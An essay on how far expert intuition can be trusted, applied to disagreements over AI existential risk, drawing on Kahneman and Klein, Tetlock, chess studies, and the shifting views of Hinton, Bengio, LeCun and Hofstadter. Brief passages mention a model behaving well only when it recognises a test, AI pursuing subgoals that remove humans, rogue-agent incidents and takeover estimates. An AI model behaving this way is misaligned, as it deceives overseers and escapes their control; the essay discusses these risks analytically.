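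The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition is very good. They expected to disagree about experts but mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert has to have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in one neonatal unit met both conditions and could spot babies with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how.

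Chess meets the conditions about as well as almost any human activity. A good move in a given position is always good, and a player learns the result of a game within hours. Masters need about 10,000 hours of practice, during which they learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns immediately. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Kahneman and Klein imagine that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived as girls. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody could say how.

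A catastrophe caused by AI clearly fails the second condition, since nobody has seen one, and it may well fail the first. But an AI engineer's hunches about the next model may be skilled, because engineers find out fairly quickly whether a change in training method has improved a model. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven competence "fractionated expertise" and think most professionals have it. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud.

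Good feedback also goes out of date when the environment changes. Kaufman had years of experience with odds chess, but the engines trained for it still surprised him.

Sometimes feedback misleads experts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. AI developers could make a milder version of this mistake if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, because they would think it was safer than it is. A safety researcher who spends their days designing situations to make models misbehave could end up thinking models are more dangerous than they are.

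An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate. People often feel confident because the evidence fits together neatly, even when it is weak. They also tend to answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. When asked how likely AI is to end humanity, they may instead judge how clever the last chatbot they used seemed.

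Kahneman and Klein describe professionals, such as weather forecasters and engineers, who typically resist giving opinions outside their area. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, showed some of this restraint in 2011 when asked how likely human extinction would be within a year of roughly human-level AI. He said it might be 5% or 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

### Whether chess makes people better at anything else

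Chess players score higher than other people on tests of general mental ability. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, put the average difference at half a standard deviation, so a typical chess player would outscore about 69% of non-players. But this could be because cleverer people take up chess and stick with it.

To find out, they pooled experiments that taught children chess or music, or trained their working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time), and then measured something else, such as intelligence or mathematics. Chess lessons seemed to raise scores by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. But many studies compared the trained children with children who did nothing new, and any exciting new activity might raise scores for a while. The table shows how the gain changed when the comparison group also got a new activity.

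| Training | Gain over children who did nothing new | Gain over children who did another new activity |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Only one chess study had a comparison group of the second kind, and its gain was 0.10. By contrast, working-memory training improved other memory tasks by about 0.45, whichever kind of comparison group the researchers used. People get better at what they practise and at very similar tasks. Sala and Gobet conclude that chess players' intelligence mostly reflects who takes up the game.

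The result for music is disputed. *Near and far transfer* reanalyses the data from a later paper by the same two researchers and argues that they left out some favourable results for the music groups but not for the comparison groups. When it treated both alike, it found a significant benefit from music.

These experiments also measured children's test scores, which are very different from a grandmaster's judgement of new technology. They still weaken the idea that brilliance at chess should make a person's views on other subjects more reliable, but they have no bearing on what Kasparov learned directly, such as how it feels to play an opponent that never gets tired or complacent. That knowledge is useful for thinking about AI to the extent that the situations are alike.

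### Missing a better answer

Knowledge can hinder experts even in their own field. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) showed 34 strong players a chess position and asked for the shortest way to win. The position allowed a five-move checkmate that every good player knows, in which White gives up the queen to trap Black's king behind its own pieces, and a less familiar mate in three. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the position again with one bishop moved to rule out the familiar mate. Twenty-four weaker players saw only this second version.

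| Level | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the shorter mate when the familiar one was possible | Found it when the familiar one was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 5.5 | 100% | not needed |
| International master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
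| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

All the experts could see the shorter mate once the familiar one was no longer possible. When both were possible, they did about as well as players 600 Elo points (three standard deviations) weaker, who would normally score about 3% against them. The groups were small (half of the international masters is three people), but a second experiment with 36 other experts and four more ordinary positions produced a similar pattern.

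The players did not realise how strong the effect was. Twelve other experts who saw both solutions guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but none did. The candidate masters believed they had looked for a better solution. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tracked the eyes of another group of players at this level. These players said they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar mate.

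Experts don't always stick with a familiar idea. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder, and every expert avoided it. So the risk of sticking with a first idea is greatest when it is good enough that nothing forces a person to drop it.

Ideas about AI risk often fit some of the facts and can't be decisively refuted. A sceptic who has seen many technology panics come to nothing has one such familiar pattern in mind, and a worried person who thinks of species that humans wiped out has another. Bilalić and colleagues suspect that the mechanism they studied in chess players, in which a familiar idea draws attention away from better ones, also helps to explain why scientists cling to favourite theories, but this is still a guess. The chess players searched for only about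 ten seconds, whereas people spend years thinking about AI. The sceptical forecasters who studied the case for concern for 80 hours had plenty of time to consider other ideas, though they may still have kept returning to the familiar one.

The strongest chess players resisted best, which is encouraging for experts in general. But grandmasters had solved thousands of similar problems, and nobody has had that kind of practice with superintelligence.

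### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Experts also need to know where their knowledge stops. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes how Stav Atir and colleagues asked 100 people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and their familiarity with 15 financial terms. The researchers had made up three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms. Another 49 people took a similar test after being warned that some terms would be fake, and the self-rated experts still claimed to know terms such as "meta-toxins".

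The researchers then tried to change people's sense of their own expertise. They gave some people an easy quiz on US geography, some a hard one and some none. Those who took the easy quiz rated themselves as more knowledgeable and were more likely to say they recognised places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Random assignment makes this the best evidence that feeling like an expert causes the false claims.

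All of these people were experts only by their own account, but the press often reports the result as a finding about experts. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) show why that is wrong in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* They pooled 17 studies and also compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. They found that people who actually knew more about a subject were less likely to claim knowledge of fake terms in it, though they describe this protection as modest.

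Knowing machine learning well should therefore help a person notice what they don't know about it. It may not help them judge how much they know about epidemics or politics, and success in one field can easily make someone feel expert in others.

The studies also expose a weakness in Severin Field's survey, which asked AI researchers to rate their own familiarity with ideas such as instrumental convergence. Some of the apparent link between familiarity and worry could come from people who feel like experts on AI safety and so claim to know more of its terms than they do. Including one or two plausible invented terms, such as "convergent oversight", would have shown how large the problem was.

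### Twenty years of political forecasts

According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions about real events. Some questions fell inside an expert's field and some outside it. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts saw three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and judged how likely each one was.

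The experts usually had a doctorate and had worked in their field for 12 years on average. They barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and they did worse than simple rules that expected recent trends to continue. They easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. They were no more accurate when forecasting in their own field than outside it, but they were more confident.

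Style of thinking made more difference. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, from foxes, who piece together many small and sometimes conflicting ideas. Foxes forecast better, partly because they were more willing to change their minds. When events surprised them, foxes changed their estimates by 59% of the amount the rules of probability required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If a surprise should have raised an estimate from 30% to 60%, a fox would typically have raised it to about 48% and a hedgehog to about 36%.

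Foxes were especially prone to overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts to break a question into such scenarios. For the question of whether Quebec would leave Canada, these were combinations of election results, referendum results and economic conditions. The experts' probabilities had added up to 100% for the simple question, but the totals for the detailed scenarios averaged 158%, and 209% among foxes. A scenario seems more likely once someone has spelled it out. In the same way, a worried person who imagines ten routes to extinction could overestimate the total risk, and a sceptic who imagines ten ways to stop a rogue AI could overestimate our chances of stopping it.

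Tetlock may have judged his experts a little too harshly. Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were difficult and left out silly answers, which made random guessing among three options look better than it should. The participants also had little at stake in the survey. Specialist knowledge does sometimes help. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave much higher chances than superforecasters to the progress that AI then made. Those forecasts covered a few years and dealt with questions close to the experts' daily work, which is roughly where Kahneman and Klein would expect skill.

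Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures. But the media reward experts who are strident and claim to know more than they do. Kasparov makes the same complaint about people who predict doom, though it applies just as well to sceptics who get headlines by calling their opponents deluded.

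The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme mistakes tended to cancel out. This is a reason to give pooled opinion more weight than the opinion of any one famous scientist, provided that the people in the pool don't all make the same mistake.

### Trespassing

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then insisted, against the medical evidence, that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat serious diseases. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) uses him as an example of a trespasser, someone competent in one field who passes judgement in another where they are not. Ballantyne defines expertise as having enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Pauling had both in chemistry but lacked at least one in medicine.

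Trespassing is hard to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. His example is what killed the dinosaurs, a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. Whether AI could wipe out humanity is at least as mixed a question, so practically everyone with a firm opinion on all of it is trespassing in some field outside their own.

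Ballantyne distinguishes investigating a question outside one's field, which is often fine, from holding confident views about it. People can also acquire the expertise they lack. When neuroscientists said they had shown that free will is an illusion, the philosopher Alfred Mele learned enough of the science to assess their case.

In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are more lenient about who may trespass into other fields, because they think people bring useful skills and evidence from their own fields more often than philosophers have recognised. But they say a trespasser must also judge well whom to defer to and how much, which includes taking the experts' existing debates very seriously.

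Michael I. Jordan criticizes people who worry about AI largely for judging questions outside their expertise. He told Cerf that he doesn't see a real fear of extinction among researchers, only among young people at the AI companies. In his view, many of them aren't really engineers, come from philosophy or the humanities, and have never built real products for real people. That may be true of some of them, but a philosophy graduate may know the arguments about goals and power better than an engineer does, and an engineer who dismisses extinction is also judging questions outside engineering, such as those in biology and politics. Jordan's criticism also can't explain why some of the most distinguished researchers in his own field are among the most worried.

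### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun have unusually similar technical backgrounds. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. LeCun worked in Hinton's group in Toronto in the 1980s, Bengio and LeCun were colleagues at Bell Labs, and in 2015 the three co-wrote a well-known review of deep learning in *Nature*.

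Hinton changed his mind in 2023 and left Google to speak freely. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he came to believe that digital networks might learn better than brains do. Thousands of identical copies of a network can each learn something different and share it almost at once by combining their weights, whereas people have to explain things to each other slowly, in words.

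He expects danger essentially because of instrumental convergence. In September 2026, the month he addressed a briefing for US senators, he explained that AI systems might kill people even if no human wanted them to. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him on what the systems prioritize now: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." While pursuing that goal, they might arrive at subgoals that made them want to get rid of us. By 20 November he was telling Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that people are creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind.

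In 2024 Hinton said that he personally put the existential risk above 50%, as quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. He usually gave a figure of 10% to 20% in public, because he also allowed for the opinions of less worried colleagues. Levy and Varley recommend this kind of deference. Since his public figure already includes the views of people like LeCun, it isn't a separate piece of evidence.

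Bengio became worried at about the same time. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might take only a few years or a couple of decades. That year he put the chance of a catastrophe at around 20%. He said he had been asking people for weeks to "convince me that we shouldn't worry", because he would be much happier if they could, but nobody had managed it.

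Bengio worries most about AI that acts by itself. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. After the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026, he concluded that humanity is losing control of AI. He and Hinton now hold similar views, but Bengio has put more of his effort into a specific technical alternative.

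LeCun still expects AI to advance gradually enough for people to keep it safe. According to iNews24, he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that an AI takeover is science fiction, that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports that LeCun called effective altruism "super toxic". The movement's influence may explain some of the alarm at AI companies, but it's a poor explanation for why Hinton and Bengio became alarmed after long careers building neural networks.

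Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all think machines will eventually be more intelligent than people, and both Bengio and LeCun want to replace today's language models with something safer. They disagree about how near the danger is and whether people will be able to fix mistakes as they go. Skill in designing neural networks is relevant to the first question but much less to the second. Even with that skill, they disagree about the first because Hinton thinks language models really understand what they write, while LeCun thinks their understanding is shallow.

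Their employers might also have influenced them. LeCun was at Meta, which had good commercial reasons to play down the danger, and now runs a company that sells an alternative to language models. But Hinton became alarmed while still at Google, where he worked for a decade. Bengio stayed mostly in universities, but his new organisation depends on donors who take AI risk seriously. A critic could point to some interest in each case, so their motives don't show who is right.

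### Hofstadter's mistake about chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would need general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

When Deep Blue began winning games against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter concluded that he had been wrong about chess. A machine could apparently play it superbly without deep thought, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. This conclusion was sensible, and it let him keep his broader belief that machines with minds like ours were very far off.

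In a 2023 interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, Hofstadter described how computers had reached one supposedly unreachable goal after another, from chess and Go to translation and then answering questions in fluent prose. A year earlier he had written in *The Economist* that the language model GPT-3 was clueless. When asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it had given a time. By the time of the interview, he expected machines to surpass people soon, though he had once thought that might take hundreds of years. He called the collapse of his core beliefs "a very traumatic experience".

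A person can explain away one surprise by deciding that the task was easier than it looked. After five or six surprises in the same direction, it becomes more likely that the person has a faulty way of judging which tasks need a mind. Hofstadter got feedback on his predictions only a few times in 40 years, so he learned slowly.

Hofstadter changed his mind mostly about capability, the first step in the argument for existential risk. Much of his distress comes from the fear that machines might make human minds look trivial, which he had already voiced at a meeting at Google years before ChatGPT. Someone could share that fear and still expect humanity to survive. His experience is therefore a reason to doubt claims that AI will never do some particular thing, but it is much weaker evidence about what a very capable AI would want.

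### Other changes of mind

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, and that two years earlier it had been about 20%. In odds, that is a move from 1 to 4 to at least 4 to 1, a sixteenfold increase:

(0.80 / 0.20) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 4 / 0.25 = 16

That change in his estimate is justified only if what Hendrycks learned in those two years was at least sixteen times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. AI advanced quickly between 2021 and 2023, but one would also expect fast progress in a world where AI turns out well. So either he also learned a good deal about the later steps of the argument, or at least one of the two figures was off.

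Paul Christiano's two estimates show how comparing such numbers too quickly can mislead. In 2023 he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His November 2026 estimate, a "coin flip", sounds almost the same, but it covers only AI takeover, over the next three years, if development goes as fast as possible. He now sees the danger as much closer.

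Well-known researchers who have moved towards scepticism are harder to find. Ben Garfinkel is perhaps the closest example. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and belonged to the community that had done most to develop the case for concern. On the *80,000 Hours* podcast in 2020, he argued that the classic arguments had received far too little scrutiny and relied on vague concepts such as "optimisation power". He still supported more work on AI safety, so he was criticising the arguments more than doubting the risk. Among less famous people, some of the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also became a little less worried.

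This imbalance doesn't prove that the evidence favours worry. Newspapers cover a pioneer who becomes frightened of his own invention, but few would cover one who had calmed down. The quotations from Hendrycks, Hinton and Bengio appear on a website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and that website deliberately collects statements from alarmed scientists. Someone who stops worrying may also go back to other work without announcing it. But part of the imbalance is probably real, because AI has repeatedly advanced faster than most experts expected, which gives people a reason to become more worried, and no event so far could have given worried people a comparable shock in the other direction.

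### What a shared training can show

The disagreement among Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shows that expertise in neural networks doesn't force anyone to a particular conclusion about extinction, but it could still influence their views. If training in the field doubled the odds each person gave to a catastrophe, someone who would otherwise have said 33% would say 50%, and someone who would otherwise have said 0.01% would say 0.02%. They would still disagree just as much, even though training had affected both. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to compare people trained in the field with similar people trained in something else.

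Three people are also far too few to support a general conclusion, and people quote these three together because they disagree, with LeCun less worried than the other two.

A change of mind in one person is in some ways a better comparison, because that person's earlier learning, temperament and most of their history stay the same. Hinton and Bengio had practically the same training in 2022 as in 2023, but the systems they saw behaved differently, so their earlier calm can't have followed from their training alone. LeCun saw the same systems and stayed calm. The disagreement must therefore come partly from what each of them expected beforehand and what he thought a fluent chatbot was evidence of.

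Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell are a similar pair. She was his doctoral student, and together they developed a program that solved analogy puzzles, so they learned to ask the same questions about what counts as understanding. Recent AI systems left him badly shaken. Mitchell kept finding simple rules that the systems failed to grasp, and in June 2023 she and LeCun debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark publicly in Toronto, arguing that AI is not an existential threat.
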